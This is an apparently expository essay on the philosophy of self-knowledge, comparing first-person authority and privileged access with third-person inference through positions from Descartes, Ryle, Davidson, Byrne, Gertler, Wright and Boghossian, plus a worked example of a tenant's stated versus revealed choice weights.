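# First-person authority and inference from behaviour: who knows an agent's mind better?

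## What it means to know a mind from the inside or from the outside

Self-knowledge, as philosophers use the term, is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. A woman can say at once whether her foot hurts, while the man beside her has to judge from her limp, her wince or what she tells him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have believed that knowledge of one's own mind differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, including other people's minds, though they agree on little about what the difference is. A minority think the difference is not deep. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people's advantage over others in knowing their own minds is at most one of degree, and that it comes from always being present to observe their own behaviour.

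The disagreement has practical consequences. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that many effective therapies are based on the idea that patients can become aware of the causes of their bad decisions. Designers of "nudges", who change how options are presented rather than how people deliberate, draw on the opposite idea, that people mostly do not know what drives their choices.

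### Authority, access and inference

First-person authority is the presumption that what an agent sincerely says about its own mind is true, unless there is special reason for doubt. In a 1984 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson noted a puzzling asymmetry: listeners presume that speakers are not mistaken when they claim a belief, hope, desire or intention of their own, but not when they describe somebody else's. A claim of the first kind is a self-ascription, which is a statement or belief that one is in a certain mental state, such as "I am angry".

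Privileged access is a way of learning about one's own states that is closed to others and more secure than their methods, though a method can be closed to others without being more secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) develops an analogy from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which only one person in a room is looking through a kaleidoscope. The others should ask the viewer which colour dominates, but the viewer may be colour-blind without knowing it, and people familiar with the toy's design may know better than the viewer that the pattern has six sides. Wright himself thought that people must know their own minds more securely than the viewer knows the pattern.

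Introspection is the way an agent learns about its own current mental states without relying on its outward behaviour. Philosophers mostly agree that it concerns only one's own mind, in the present or the very recent past, but they disagree about nearly everything else, including whether it takes effort and whether it detects states that were already there. Someone who sees her scowl in a mirror and concludes that she is angry has learned something about her own mind, but not by introspection.

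Third-person inference means working out an agent's mental states from conduct, words, face and circumstances, which anyone could observe. It is defined by the kind of evidence used, so agents can also apply it to themselves, as a man does when he notices that he keeps driving across town for Thai food and decides that he must like it. A listener who simply believes what an agent reports is also working from the outside, because words are public evidence.

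Authority and access can each exist without the other. Wolfgang Barz, in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, insists that authority belongs to what people say, whereas access concerns the beliefs they form and how they form them. A baby with earache presumably feels it as nobody else can, but makes no statement that anyone could defer to. *The First-Person Authority of Children* criticises the accepted view among philosophers for tying authority to expressing self-knowledge in language, which has tended to leave children out.

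Listeners may owe a speaker deference about her own beliefs even when she has no better evidence than they do. Davidson observes that people normally ascribe beliefs to themselves without evidence, and that claims made without evidence do not generally deserve more trust than claims based on it. The speaker's authority must therefore have another source. One proposal is that it comes from the rules of conversation. Someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has ordinarily misunderstood how such talk works, whatever either person knows.

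Philosophers disagree about what it takes to overturn the presumption. On Casey Doyle's 2021 definition, which Barz examines, a doubter needs both evidence that the statement is false and evidence that justifies an explanation of the speaker's mistake. Suppose a friend who never drinks coffee says that she wants a cup. Her history is evidence against her statement, but on Doyle's view her host should still believe her unless he also has an explanation for the mistake, such as that she is drunk or trying to fit in. If she instead says that their friend Tom is upset about last night's baseball, and the host knows that Tom does not care for baseball, he can disbelieve her without explaining why she got it wrong.

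Barz replies with the example of Ralph, a professor adapted from Eric Schwitzgebel's work. Ralph says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but he systematically treats women as less intelligent. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' esteem or deceiving himself to protect his self-image, and the evidence may favour neither explanation. Doyle's rule would then require everyone to believe him. The rule could be relaxed so that a doubter need only know that some explanation exists, but that would make it trivial, because every error has some explanation.

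Benjamin Winokur offers another definition, a comparative one, on which a listener has more reason, other things equal, to believe Susan's "I have a toothache" than Peggy's "Susan has a toothache". Barz denies this too, because the same further evidence (groans, a decayed tooth, a brain scan) would fully justify either belief. That seems too quick, since evidence that is enough for both beliefs may be more than one of them needs. Ralph's case is harder to answer. It is compatible with the everyday presumption, but it shows that a long enough record of conduct can defeat it.

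### Five things to know about an agent

"Knowing someone's mind" covers at least five different achievements. An invented tenant who has just signed a lease can serve for all of them.

Many philosophers hold that a sensation, such as a headache, is the same thing as how it feels. If so, a person has little room to be wrong about her own headache, and an outsider has even less room to correct her. Medical researchers take a similar approach, and generally don't let any behavioural or physiological measure override a patient's report of current pain.

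She is also nervous about the move. She feels the nervousness, but it also comes with a short temper and a habit of rereading the lease, both of which her sister can see. People sometimes mislabel such states. Maja Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, gives the example of someone who reflects too hastily and thinks she is exhausted and low when she is really very hungry.

She also has attitudes, meaning beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states directed at something. Suppose she believes that her new street is quiet. Part of having that belief is being disposed to act on it, for example by not buying earplugs, and to be surprised by a lorry at three in the morning. Davidson argues that this is why people can be wrong about their own attitudes, since dispositions show themselves in various ways and over time.

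A woman thinks of herself as thrifty. Thrift is a lasting trait, but introspection reveals only her present state of mind. Contemporary philosophers generally do not believe that people can introspect their character traits directly, so her opinion of her own thrift may rest on much the same evidence as her sister's opinion of it.

Last, she says that she took the flat for its light. That is her stated reason, which is what she says moved her, whether or not it did. A driver is a factor that, if changed, would have changed what the agent did. If light was not a driver but she sincerely believes it was, having made up the account without knowing it, she has confabulated. A counterfactual test checks whether something was a driver by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Here the question is whether she would have signed for a darker flat at the same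 rent, and a clear view of her present feelings does not obviously settle that.

An answer for one of these targets therefore may not hold for another. People may not gain all their self-knowledge through a single process, and the evidence available to outsiders varies just as much. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson doubted that people know the causes of their own behaviour, but allowed that they can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". Davidson finds that a speaker's authority can differ even within a single sentence. If a man says he noticed that the house was on fire, he has special authority about whether he believes there was a fire, but not about whether there was one. Davidson calls the responsibility "mixed and complex" when it comes to how the fire caused the belief.

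### The agent against a matched observer

If the tenant describes her reasons correctly, her accuracy alone does not show how she arrived at the description. She may have known her reasons from the inside, inferred them from her own choices as a stranger would, or relied on the common opinion that people care about rent.

A matched observer can help test whether an agent has private access to its own mind. This observer is a person or model given the same public evidence as the agent and asked the same question about the agent. If both have the record of the agent's behaviour and similar common sense, any advantage the agent still has suggests private access.

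The tenant's case shows how the scoring works. Imagine that she has chosen between many pairs of flats, each with a score from 0 to 1 for low rent, for light and for quiet. A simple model of her choices gives every flat a value:

value = (weight on rent × rent score) + (weight on light × light score) + (weight on quiet × quiet score)

The model predicts that she will choose the flat with the higher value. An analyst looks for the weights that best reproduce her choices, then asks her and an observer who has seen all those choices to state the weights they think she used.

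| | Rent | Light | Quiet | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that fit her choices | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Tenant's own report | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Observer's guess | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The tenant misses by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 0.33. The observer wins, missing by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.07.

The difference also affects prediction. Take a cheap, dim flat with scores of 0.9 for rent, 0.2 for light and 0.5 for quiet, and an expensive, bright one with scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The fitted weights give the cheap flat a total of 0.72 and the bright one 0.51. The observer's weights also put the cheap flat ahead, by 0.65 to 0.56. The tenant's own weights put the bright one ahead, by 0.72 to 0.40, so anyone who relied on her account would predict the wrong choice. A faithful explanation names the factors that drove the behaviour, so it helps predict what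 the agent does in related cases. The observer's account, unlike the tenant's, is close to faithful.

Her defeat does not prove that she lacks private access. She may have had it but answered instead from a belief that she is someone who loves sunlight. A draw would not prove this either, because an observer can sometimes infer from outside exactly what an agent knows from within.

Morris and colleagues ran a real version of this comparison, in which participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted models to the choices and asked observers to estimate the weights, with each observer seeing one participant's choices. In this experiment, the participants were more accurate than the observers. Laziness among the observers could not easily explain the gap, because the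 researchers paid only the observers for accuracy.

Even an advantage of that kind need not come from introspection. An agent may remember earlier choices that the observer never saw, or have a private theory about herself ("I would hate a small home") that happens to be right. Either would make her reports more accurate without her having observed how she made the decision. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such explanations, for example by checking whether people with more experience of choosing homes gave more accurate reports. They found none, but still do not rule these explanations out. An agent's advantage over an observer is therefore evidence that she has private information, but further work is needed to show that the information comes from introspection.

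### The calibration problem

All this assumes that someone can check the answers. The tenant's true weights were derived from her choices, independently of what she said about them, but nobody has a comparable independent measure of her headache.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman named this difficulty the problem of calibration in 2004. As Spener quotes him, a theory of introspection has to "fix its range of epistemic success", meaning the conditions under which introspection works well enough and the kinds of state about which it tends to be accurate. A laboratory can check a new thermometer against an old one, but checking introspection requires some other measure of the hidden state, and researchers validated many such measures by self-report. A brain scan, for example, can serve as a sign of pain only because people in the scanner said when they were in pain. If a scan later conflicts with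 a patient's report, it is unclear which to correct. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*, cognitive scientists often work around this by using people's reports as data without taking them at face value, but that leaves open how far any given report is true.

The history of thermometers is somewhat encouraging. Early makers justified their instruments by showing that they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and people later came, reasonably, to trust the instruments over the sensations. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading for that water, and the sensations are plainly wrong.

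Andy Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, thinks the comparison is useful but incomplete. A bucket of water cannot be both warm and cool, but two people can have different experiences, so if one reports faint mental images and another reports none, both may be right. Mckilliam argues that scientists can still detect errors in such cases by repeatedly asking which explanation best fits the regularities they find and revising their measures accordingly. Spener starts from abilities. People credit a walker with accurate sight because that helps explain how she finds her way home, and Spener argues that they may likewise trust an introspective judgement when its accuracy helps explain something the person can reliably do.

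Self-reports are hardest to calibrate when they describe sensations. Reports of attitudes are not much easier, since philosophers accept no practical measure of attitudes as generally overriding what people say. To test what drives a tenant's choices, an experimenter can change the rent and watch what happens. But estimating how much each factor mattered by fitting weights to the choices requires assumptions, such as that the tenant weighed things the same way throughout.

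Language models allow still closer checks. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one small piece at a time. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text, and researchers can record and alter them. Many models also write out visible reasoning, or a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Developers can train a finished model further, on new examples or on scores for its answers, so an experimenter can train a known habit into a model and then ask the model about it.

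## The view that agents have special access to their own minds

People can defend privileged access without holding that agents are always right about themselves. Even René Descartes, whom philosophers usually treat as the extreme case, claimed less than his reputation suggests. In 1641 he imagined that a powerful demon was deceiving him about everything outside his mind. He could still say, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* quotes him, "I certainly seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed". The demon could deceive him about whether there was a fire or a room, but not about how things seemed to him.

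Three years later Descartes added a restriction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. People can perceive their sensations, emotions and appetites clearly if they take great care to judge no more than they are inwardly aware of. He thought this rule very hard to follow. "I feel warmth" might satisfy it, but "the fire is warming me" breaks it by also making a claim about the fire.

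Two stronger claims are often attributed to him. Infallibility is the claim that nobody can be mistaken about which mental state she is in. Omniscience is the claim that nobody can be in a mental state without knowing it. Suppose that Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist tells her that she doesn't, and she believes him. She is wrong about her own attitude and unaware of her trust. This refutes both claims in their general form, but not the narrower claim that introspection is infallible, because Kate relied on the therapist's word rather than on introspection.

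The philosopher Paul Churchland challenged the narrower claim with a story about a captured spy. The spy's torturers briefly press a hot iron to his back nineteen times, then secretly switch to an ice cube. Churchland expected that the spy would at first think he was in pain. This is a guess that would be unethical to test, and a defender can reply that expecting pain so strongly might make the spy really feel it for a moment. Still, few philosophers now defend infallibility even for introspection.

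In *Introspection, Seriously*, Uriah Kriegel replaces both strong claims with two modest ones. He claims that a person is more likely to be having an experience if introspection indicates it than if introspection indicates its absence, and that she is more likely to detect an experience when she is having it than when she isn't. He compares introspection to his sense of smell, which is useful but not superb. That much reliability makes self-reports worth considering, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable than an observer, so defenders of privileged access need a stronger claim.

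### Acquaintance

In 1912, Bertrand Russell offered one account of this special access, which he called acquaintance. A person is acquainted with something when she is directly aware of it, without inferring it from anything else. His test was whether she can doubt that the thing exists. She can doubt that the table in front of her exists, because she sees it only after light reflects off it onto her retina, and something else might have caused the same visual experience. She cannot doubt her own pain in this way, because her awareness of it doesn't depend on any such intermediate step.

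Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a more cautious version, and begins by asking the reader to pinch herself gently and attend to how it feels. Some judgements made in this way, Gertler holds, have three features:

- The judgement has a direct tie to the fact that makes it true, and the tie is more than cause and effect.
- Its justification depends only on the person's conscious states at that moment.
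- It has stronger justification than any judgement about matters of fact that lacks those two features.

A person's thought about her current feeling is tied to that feeling more directly than a thought about something she sees is tied to its object. Suppose someone at a party points and says "that man drinking a martini". She picks out Mr Smith because his presence caused her to have a certain impression, which she could still have if his glass held only water. When she is pinched, attends to the feeling and thinks "I am now having this feeling", the feeling is the impression, not merely its cause, so without it the word "this" would pick out nothing. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), David Chalmers describes a person as "taking up" the quality of an experience into the concept she forms of it.

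The old speckled hen objection is that seeing a hen with 48 speckles is presumably a different experience from seeing one with 47, but hardly anyone could tell which experience she was having. Gertler can accept this because she claims only that *some* introspective judgements are highly secure. She compares introspection to arithmetic, where pure reasoning can justify an answer very strongly even though people make careless mistakes and find some sums too hard.

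As Gertler points out, no single counterexample can refute the claim that some judgements are secure. But a listener who accepts that claim still needs to know whether a particular report is one of the secure ones. William James raised a related worry in 1884. He thought direct contact with a state isn't enough for self-knowledge, because the person must also classify the state correctly, for instance as pain or as cold. Churchland's spy may be right that he feels *this* but wrong to call it pain. His doctor would learn almost nothing from "this" and more from "pain", but the spy can be wrong about "pain".

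In 2000 Timothy Williamson challenged the idea of guaranteed self-knowledge in a different way, by arguing that no mental state is "luminous". A state is luminous if anyone who is in it is always in a position to know that she is. In his example, a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up so gradually that she feels hot by noon, and asks herself all morning whether she feels cold. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Her confidence will hardly have changed by then, and if it were already misplaced, she would have been right a moment earlier only by luck, which is not knowledge. If feeling cold were luminous, she would know at dawn that she feels cold, so she would still feel cold a millisecond later and know that too. Repeating this step until noon implies that she feels cold when she in fact feels hot, so Williamson concludes that feeling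 cold is not luminous.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson and Matt Duncan have drawn on acquaintance to reply that some states, such as intense sensations, may be luminous. If the feeling is part of the judgement, the judgement changes when the feeling does, so the woman no longer holds almost the same judgement when it becomes false. Even if this reply fails, the cases of ignorance that Williamson's argument requires lie near the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold. They give no reason to doubt that somebody who has just scalded her hand knows what she feels. Gertler also did not claim that people can know every experience they have.

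### Inner sense

Inner-sense theorists, including John Locke early on, think introspection is much like perception, while acquaintance theorists think the two are fundamentally different. In the 1960s David Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself. He argued that the scanning and the state it scans must be two different things, because no state can be aware of itself, just as nobody can eat himself. The connection between them is causal and can therefore fail, so a scanner might register a state that isn't there or miss one that is. Armstrong's lorry driver, who suddenly "comes to" at night and realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it, is an example of a missed state.

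In 2003, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple design for such a mechanism, which takes a mental state as input and produces the belief that one is in that state. If a man believes that the shop shuts at six, the mechanism embeds that content in a new belief, "I believe that the shop shuts at six". He doesn't have to recognise his belief by a special feeling, which is an advantage because beliefs about shop hours don't obviously feel like anything. William Lycan adds that evolution might have produced something of this kind because an animal with complicated senses, thoughts and movements needs to keep track of what its own systems are doing.

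On this view, an agent's access is special only because of how its brain happens to be connected. Armstrong accepted that one person's scanner could in principle be linked to another person's mind, which would give the scanner's owner a sort of telepathy.

Agents may have a way of learning about their own minds that no one else has, but it need not be accurate. Byrne imagines a clairvoyant to whom the winners of horse races seem simply to occur, and he could still often be wrong. Describing how an inner monitor might work doesn't show that it is accurate, so inner-sense theorists also have to show that it is, and for which mental states.

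Sydney Shoemaker rejected the idea that introspection resembles sight. If it did, he argued in 1994, there could be people who lacked introspection but were perfectly rational and understood what beliefs and pains are. He called such people self-blind. A self-blind woman might sincerely conclude "it's snowing, but I don't believe that it is". She could not tell others what she believed, so she could not cooperate with them. She might watch herself take an aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. Shoemaker held that no rational person could be like this, so self-knowledge must be part of being rational.

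Amy Kind replied in 2003 that even if every rational creature can know its own mind, this doesn't settle *how* it does so. Her reply seems right. An animal needs working lungs to run far, but lungs are still organs that can fail. Similarly, a creature might lose some of its rationality if its inner monitor broke. Shoemaker's argument still shows how much ordinary reasoning and cooperation would suffer if people had to learn their own beliefs by watching themselves.

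### Looking outwards

However, if a friend asks the self-blind woman whether she believes it is snowing, she can answer by looking out of the window.

Gareth Evans made this observation in 1982. If somebody asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would consider facts about armies, alliances and diplomacy, the same facts he would consider if asked whether there *will* be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks "through" the belief to what it is about. Evans overstated the point when he said that he *must* answer in this way. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) point out in *Eyes Directed Outwards* that someone can know and say that she has never thought about the question and has no view.

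Alex Byrne turned the observation into a theory of how people ordinarily know their beliefs. He defends it in his half of a two-part exchange with Matthew Boyle, Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). The theory consists of one short inference, in which *p* stands for any statement about the world:

*p*, therefore I believe that *p*.

The inference from "it is raining" to "I believe it is raining" is very bad logic. Rain does not imply that anyone believes it is raining, and is poor evidence that any particular person does. But a woman who reasons this way already believes the premise that it is raining, so her conclusion is true.

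1. She looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining.
2. She moves from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining".
3. To draw a conclusion from a premise, as opposed to merely supposing it for the sake of argument, she has to believe the premise.
4. She therefore does believe that it is raining, and her conclusion about herself is true.

Her inference would reach a true conclusion even if she had mistaken a neighbour's sprinkler for a shower, because she would still believe that it is raining. Byrne takes the case of someone who believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so. His belief is false and unjustified, but if he reasons from it to "I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger", he is right about himself. By contrast, the inference "*p*, therefore I *know* that *p*" gives a false conclusion whenever the premise is false.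 The belief inference can fail only if the thinker loses her belief between premise and conclusion, a possibility that Byrne sets aside because the reasoning is so short.

If she applies the method to her friend André, she reasons "it is raining, therefore André believes that it is raining". Step 3 still guarantees that *she* believes the premise, but not that André does. He may be asleep in a room without windows. She will be right about him only if he has noticed the rain or made the same mistake about the sprinkler. Byrne's theory explains both why a person's method of knowing her own beliefs is more secure than other people's methods of knowing them and why it doesn't work on anyone else. It also requires only the abilities she already uses to find out about the weather, and no special faculty.

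Critics reply that a true conclusion is not knowledge if the reasoning behind it is bad. Byrne answers that the resulting belief could not easily have been false, and that the method deserves the benefit of the doubt because people seem to answer such questions this way. Conlan and colleagues object that a person who infers something must also be rational to accept it on that basis, and that nobody thinking clearly would treat rain as evidence about her own mind. Whether this objection defeats Byrne's account depends on whether knowledge requires good reasons that the thinker could recognise or only a reliable method, a dispute that extends far beyond self-knowledge.

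Another objection, from Gertler (2011) in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, matters more for comparing agents with observers. She argues that Byrne's method can create a belief instead of finding one. She compares it to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them and, if you succeed, believing that they are. The belief you form this way is always true, but you don't learn whether your toes were wiggling when somebody asked. Likewise, someone with no opinion about the weather may look outside, form one, and truly report it, even though they didn't hold it when they were asked.

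Richard Moran treats knowing one's own beliefs as mainly a matter of making up one's mind. Byrne objects that people have often made up their minds already. He can tell that he believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii simply by recalling that Obama was born there, without any new investigation. Gertler considers a similar restriction, under which people may use only what is already in their minds to answer questions they have never thought about, such as whether there are bicycles on the moon. Most adults would answer at once from what they already know, but Gertler argues that under this restriction they are no longer really looking outwards. They resemble a diner who looks ahead into a mirror to see who is sitting behind her.

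Conlan and colleagues raise the same worry with the example of a mother who is sure her son is innocent although somebody has caught him stealing. When asked what she believes, she answers at once. She seems to be consulting her settled opinion, since it is hard to see what facts about the world she could be consulting.

The objection limits Byrne's theory but does not refute it. His method gives a person secure knowledge of what she judges to be true when she considers the question. It gives less secure knowledge of what she believed before, and her judgement may not "stick" as a lasting disposition to act. Ralph, the professor who says men and women are equal but treats women as less intelligent, could follow the method perfectly. He could ask himself whether men and women are equally intelligent, judge that they are, and correctly report that judgement, yet behave no differently in his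 next seminar.

### Boghossian's trilemma

That gap between a judgement and a lasting belief points to a deeper difficulty. Which belief a state is depends largely on its relations to other things, including what causes it and what it leads the person to do. In 1989 Paul Boghossian asked how anyone could have privileged knowledge of such a state. *Content and Self-Knowledge* considers whether this knowledge could rest on inference, on inner observation, or on no evidence at all, and argues that none of these works.

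Inference from behaviour seems too slow to explain how we know our own thoughts. If you think that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, you know immediately that you thought it, before the thought has affected any behaviour you could infer it from. Boghossian adds that relying on inference leads to a regress. If a person can justify a belief about herself only by inferring it from another belief, and has to know that she holds that other belief, she needs a further inference to know that she holds it, and so on for ever.

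Inner observation seems to miss the facts that determine what a thought is about. Boghossian imagines a currency in which every coin has the same metal, size and design, and its value depends only on which mint produced it. You cannot tell what one of these coins is worth by looking at it. Similarly, if a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causes and effects, observing it inwardly should not reveal which it is about. Some philosophers think that what a thought is about also depends on its relations to the outside world. On their view, someone on a planet whose lakes held a different but indistinguishable liquid would not have thoughts about water, even if her brain matched an Earth-dweller's exactly. A traveller moved back and forth between the two planets in his sleep, and left on each long enough to pick up the local concepts, would not notice that his thoughts had changed.

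Boghossian gives reasons to doubt that people know their thoughts without evidence, in the way that anyone who thinks "I am here now" is automatically right. He notes that people learn more about their thoughts by paying attention, that some adults are better at it than others, and that most adults are better at it than children, as one would expect of a skill that uses information. Tyler Burge had pointed to judgements such as "I am thinking that writing requires concentration", which a person makes true by thinking them. Few judgements about one's own mind are of this kind, since "I *just now* thought that", "I fear that" and "I want that" can all be false.

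Boghossian treated the result as a paradox, in which acceptable premises lead to the unacceptable conclusion that people don't know their own minds, and admitted that he couldn't see how to resolve it. Burge and John Heil reply that someone can recognise a state without identifying the relations that make it what it is. David Pitt answers that thoughts have a distinctive feel, which people can observe, and that this counts against defining them by their relations. Byrne's inference is perhaps the neatest solution. It starts from the world instead of the person's behaviour, and it avoids the regress because she only has to *believe* the premise, not know that she believes it. But it requires giving up Boghossian's demand that she grasp why her evidence supports her conclusion. It also works for beliefs but not for thoughts she merely entertains, since entertaining a thought about composers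 doesn't involve believing it.

### The argument from extra evidence

A simpler argument in the agent's favour does not depend on these theories. The agent has all the evidence that an observer has, since she is present whenever she does or says anything. She also has inner evidence, such as feelings, images and silent speech, which the observer lacks. More evidence cannot make a judgement worse, so she should never judge her own mind less accurately than the observer does.

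Even Gilbert Ryle, who thought people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, granted that nobody can overhear another person's silent conversations with herself. The claim that agents have some extra evidence about their own minds is hard to deny, but the rest of the argument for special access is much weaker.

The agent lacks some of the evidence an observer has. She cannot see her own face as she talks about her brother, and may not hear the edge in her voice. She made all of her choices, but she probably kept no tally of them. In the example of the tenant and the flats, the tenant has mostly forgotten her choices, while the analyst has a list of them.

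Extra evidence also helps only people who weigh it properly. An ideal reasoner can ignore a poor clue, so having it does her no harm on average, though it may mislead her in a particular case. Real people don't always weigh evidence this well. Suppose that outward signs correctly indicate whether a man is jealous in 80 cases out of 100, and his own sense is right in 60. He would be right at least 80 times if he combined the two well, but only 60 if he always trusted his own sense. A friend who had only the outward signs would then be right more often than he was, despite having less evidence.

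He may have a motive for doing that, because jealousy is unflattering. His friends have motives too, but they don't usually have a stake in whether he is a jealous person. Ryle thought that people can be worse placed than others to judge themselves, since they often lack objectivity about their own case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the bickering hero and heroine who are the only people in the story who can't see that they are in love.

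The argument therefore supports the narrower claim that an agent should judge her own mind better than an observer does when her inner evidence is good, the outward signs are poor, and she has little reason to prefer one answer.

A sharp pain that she attends to while it lasts meets these conditions best, and even Boghossian allows that Descartes may have been right about sensations. A passing thought that has not yet affected anything she does comes close, because an observer has almost no evidence of it. Her knowledge of what she now judges about a plain question of fact is also secure, for the reason Byrne gives.

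Byrne extends his account to desires and intentions, but these are harder to explain than beliefs. Conlan and colleagues ask what fact about the world could play the role for "I intend to do this" that the rain plays for "I believe that it is raining". Even knowledge that one lacks a belief is less secure than knowledge that one has one. On Byrne's account, someone knows that she has no view about the weather in New Delhi from facts such as being nowhere near the city and not having read its newspapers, and she could be wrong about those facts.

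The case for special access is weakest for emotions the tenant would rather not have, beliefs that show in her conduct over months, her traits, and what drives her choices. She could have an excellent inner monitor and use Byrne's method without error, and still not know whether the light affected her choice of flat.

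## The view that an agent's authority does not rest on better evidence

Acquaintance, inner sense and Byrne's inference are rival accounts of how a person learns about her own mind, but on all three, listeners should defer to her because her method is better than theirs. Some philosophers think the authority of "I believe it is raining" comes instead from, for example, the rules for talking about minds or the speaker's power to decide what she thinks.

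Suppose Nadia says, "I intend to quit smoking." Her friend Omar has heard this four times before, correctly predicted each relapse, and now predicts another. They don't contradict each other, because Nadia is talking about what she intends now, Omar is talking about what she will do later, and people often fail to do what they really intended. But if Omar adds, "You don't even intend to," one of them must be wrong, and it matters what Omar would need to overrule her.

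### Authority as a rule of language

Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge: The Wittgensteinian Legacy*, finds one answer in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wright starts from avowals, which are self-ascriptions that a speaker makes without inference, such as "I have a headache" or "I hope that noise stops soon". Asking the speaker how she can tell is normally out of place, and it is odd for her to say that she doesn't know. Wright holds that a sincere avowal of a sensation must be true if the speaker understands it. Avowals of attitudes have weaker authority, because people can deceive themselves. Listeners may set such an avowal aside if accepting it would stop them from making the best sense of what the speaker does.

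Some self-ascriptions do rest on evidence. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine learns that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, and after thinking for a few minutes about her own dismay, she realises that he must marry no one but her. One could fairly ask Emma for her grounds, and a real person in her position could be mistaken. But self-interpretation has to start from something the person did not have to work out, and Wright points out that Emma's grounds include such an attitude, her dismay at the news.

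Perhaps listeners give the agent only the trust they give any informant. Barz argues that if listeners may believe anyone they have no reason to doubt, then "Tom is upset" gets the same presumption of truth as "I am upset". Wright replies that informants can lose this trust on a whole subject. If a man turns out to have poor colour vision, his friends stop relying on him about colours. But they cannot decide that he is sincere and understands his words, yet is chronically wrong about what he hopes, believes, fears and intends, because they would then no longer be treating him as someone who has hopes and intentions. Wright calls this authority "inalienable".

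On Wright's reading, Wittgenstein thought that nothing further explains this authority. Wright calls this position the Default View. On this view, anyone who competently ascribes attitudes accepts what a person is willing to avow, unless overriding her would make better sense of her. This practice is part of how people talk about minds and does not follow from her being well placed to observe her own.

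Wright himself raises the main objection to this view, which is that it looks dogmatic. Wittgenstein thought that philosophers wrongly treat avowals like reports of observation. But it makes sense to ask why an observer's reports are reliable, so anyone who rules out the same question about avowals must justify doing so, and any justification would be the kind of philosophical explanation that Wittgenstein rejected.

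Paul Snowdon added that people can change a mere rule. Giving the bishop a new move would produce a different game of chess, with nothing absurd about it, but it is absurd to say "I have no idea whether I have a severe headache". In a later reply, *Self-Knowledge: The Reality of Privileged Access*, Wright answers that some rules fix what makes sense to people. Another community might lack a concept of knowledge that requires truth, but to people who have that concept, "she knows it, but it's false" sounds absurd. This answers Snowdon's point about chess but not the charge of dogmatism. Wright says that he never meant to side with Wittgenstein, only to set out the problem so that Wittgenstein's answer could be considered.

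On the Default View, Omar must accept that Nadia intends to quit unless he can make better sense of her by denying it. Four relapses may not be enough, since a weak will would explain them equally well. Wright also thinks that claims about intentions must fit everything a person says and does, including what she does later. If Nadia buys a carton of cigarettes on Monday morning and never mentions quitting again, Omar could reasonably conclude that she had no such intention on Sunday, but this would not justify dismissing everything she says about her own mind.

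### Davidson on being interpretable

Davidson offers an explanation in his 1984 essay "First Person Authority". Suppose a speaker says "Wagner died happy", and she and her listener both know that she holds this sentence true. Anyone who also knows what she means by it knows what she believes. So if she knows her belief with more assurance than her listener does, she must have some advantage in knowing what she means.

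Davidson imagines two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate without help. One speaks, and the other tries to understand her using only the pattern of her sounds and whatever else is happening, including what each of them does. The best she can do is use her sounds consistently for things and situations that she thinks he can also see. She will sometimes fail, but it makes no sense for him to wonder whether she *generally* gets her own meanings wrong. If her sounds form no pattern, he cannot interpret her at all, and if they do form one, her words mostly mean what she intends them to mean. Anyone who interprets a speaker must therefore presume that she usually knows what she means, and so what she believes. The listener has to make a difficult inference about her meaning that she does not need to make herself.

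Many commentators, including Wright, have found a different argument in the essay. A speaker can always state what her sentence means by repeating it, as in "by 'Wagner died happy' I mean that Wagner died happy", while a listener who repeated her words might misstate her meaning. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*, objects that somebody who knows no Spanish can truly say "by 'está lloviendo' I mean está lloviendo" without knowing that it means "it is raining". The argument would also make speakers infallible about their meanings, and Davidson denied that they are. Hossein Khani concludes that Davidson's real explanation is the presumption without which nobody could interpret anyone.

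McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, objects that Davidson's account implies no ordinary speaker could fail to know her own mind, yet people sometimes attribute such failures to each other, apparently correctly. Davidson can reply that he only requires speakers to be right usually. This reply works for mistakes about meaning, but many failures of self-knowledge are of another kind. Kate, for example, whose therapist convinced her that she distrusted her mother, knew what "distrust" means.

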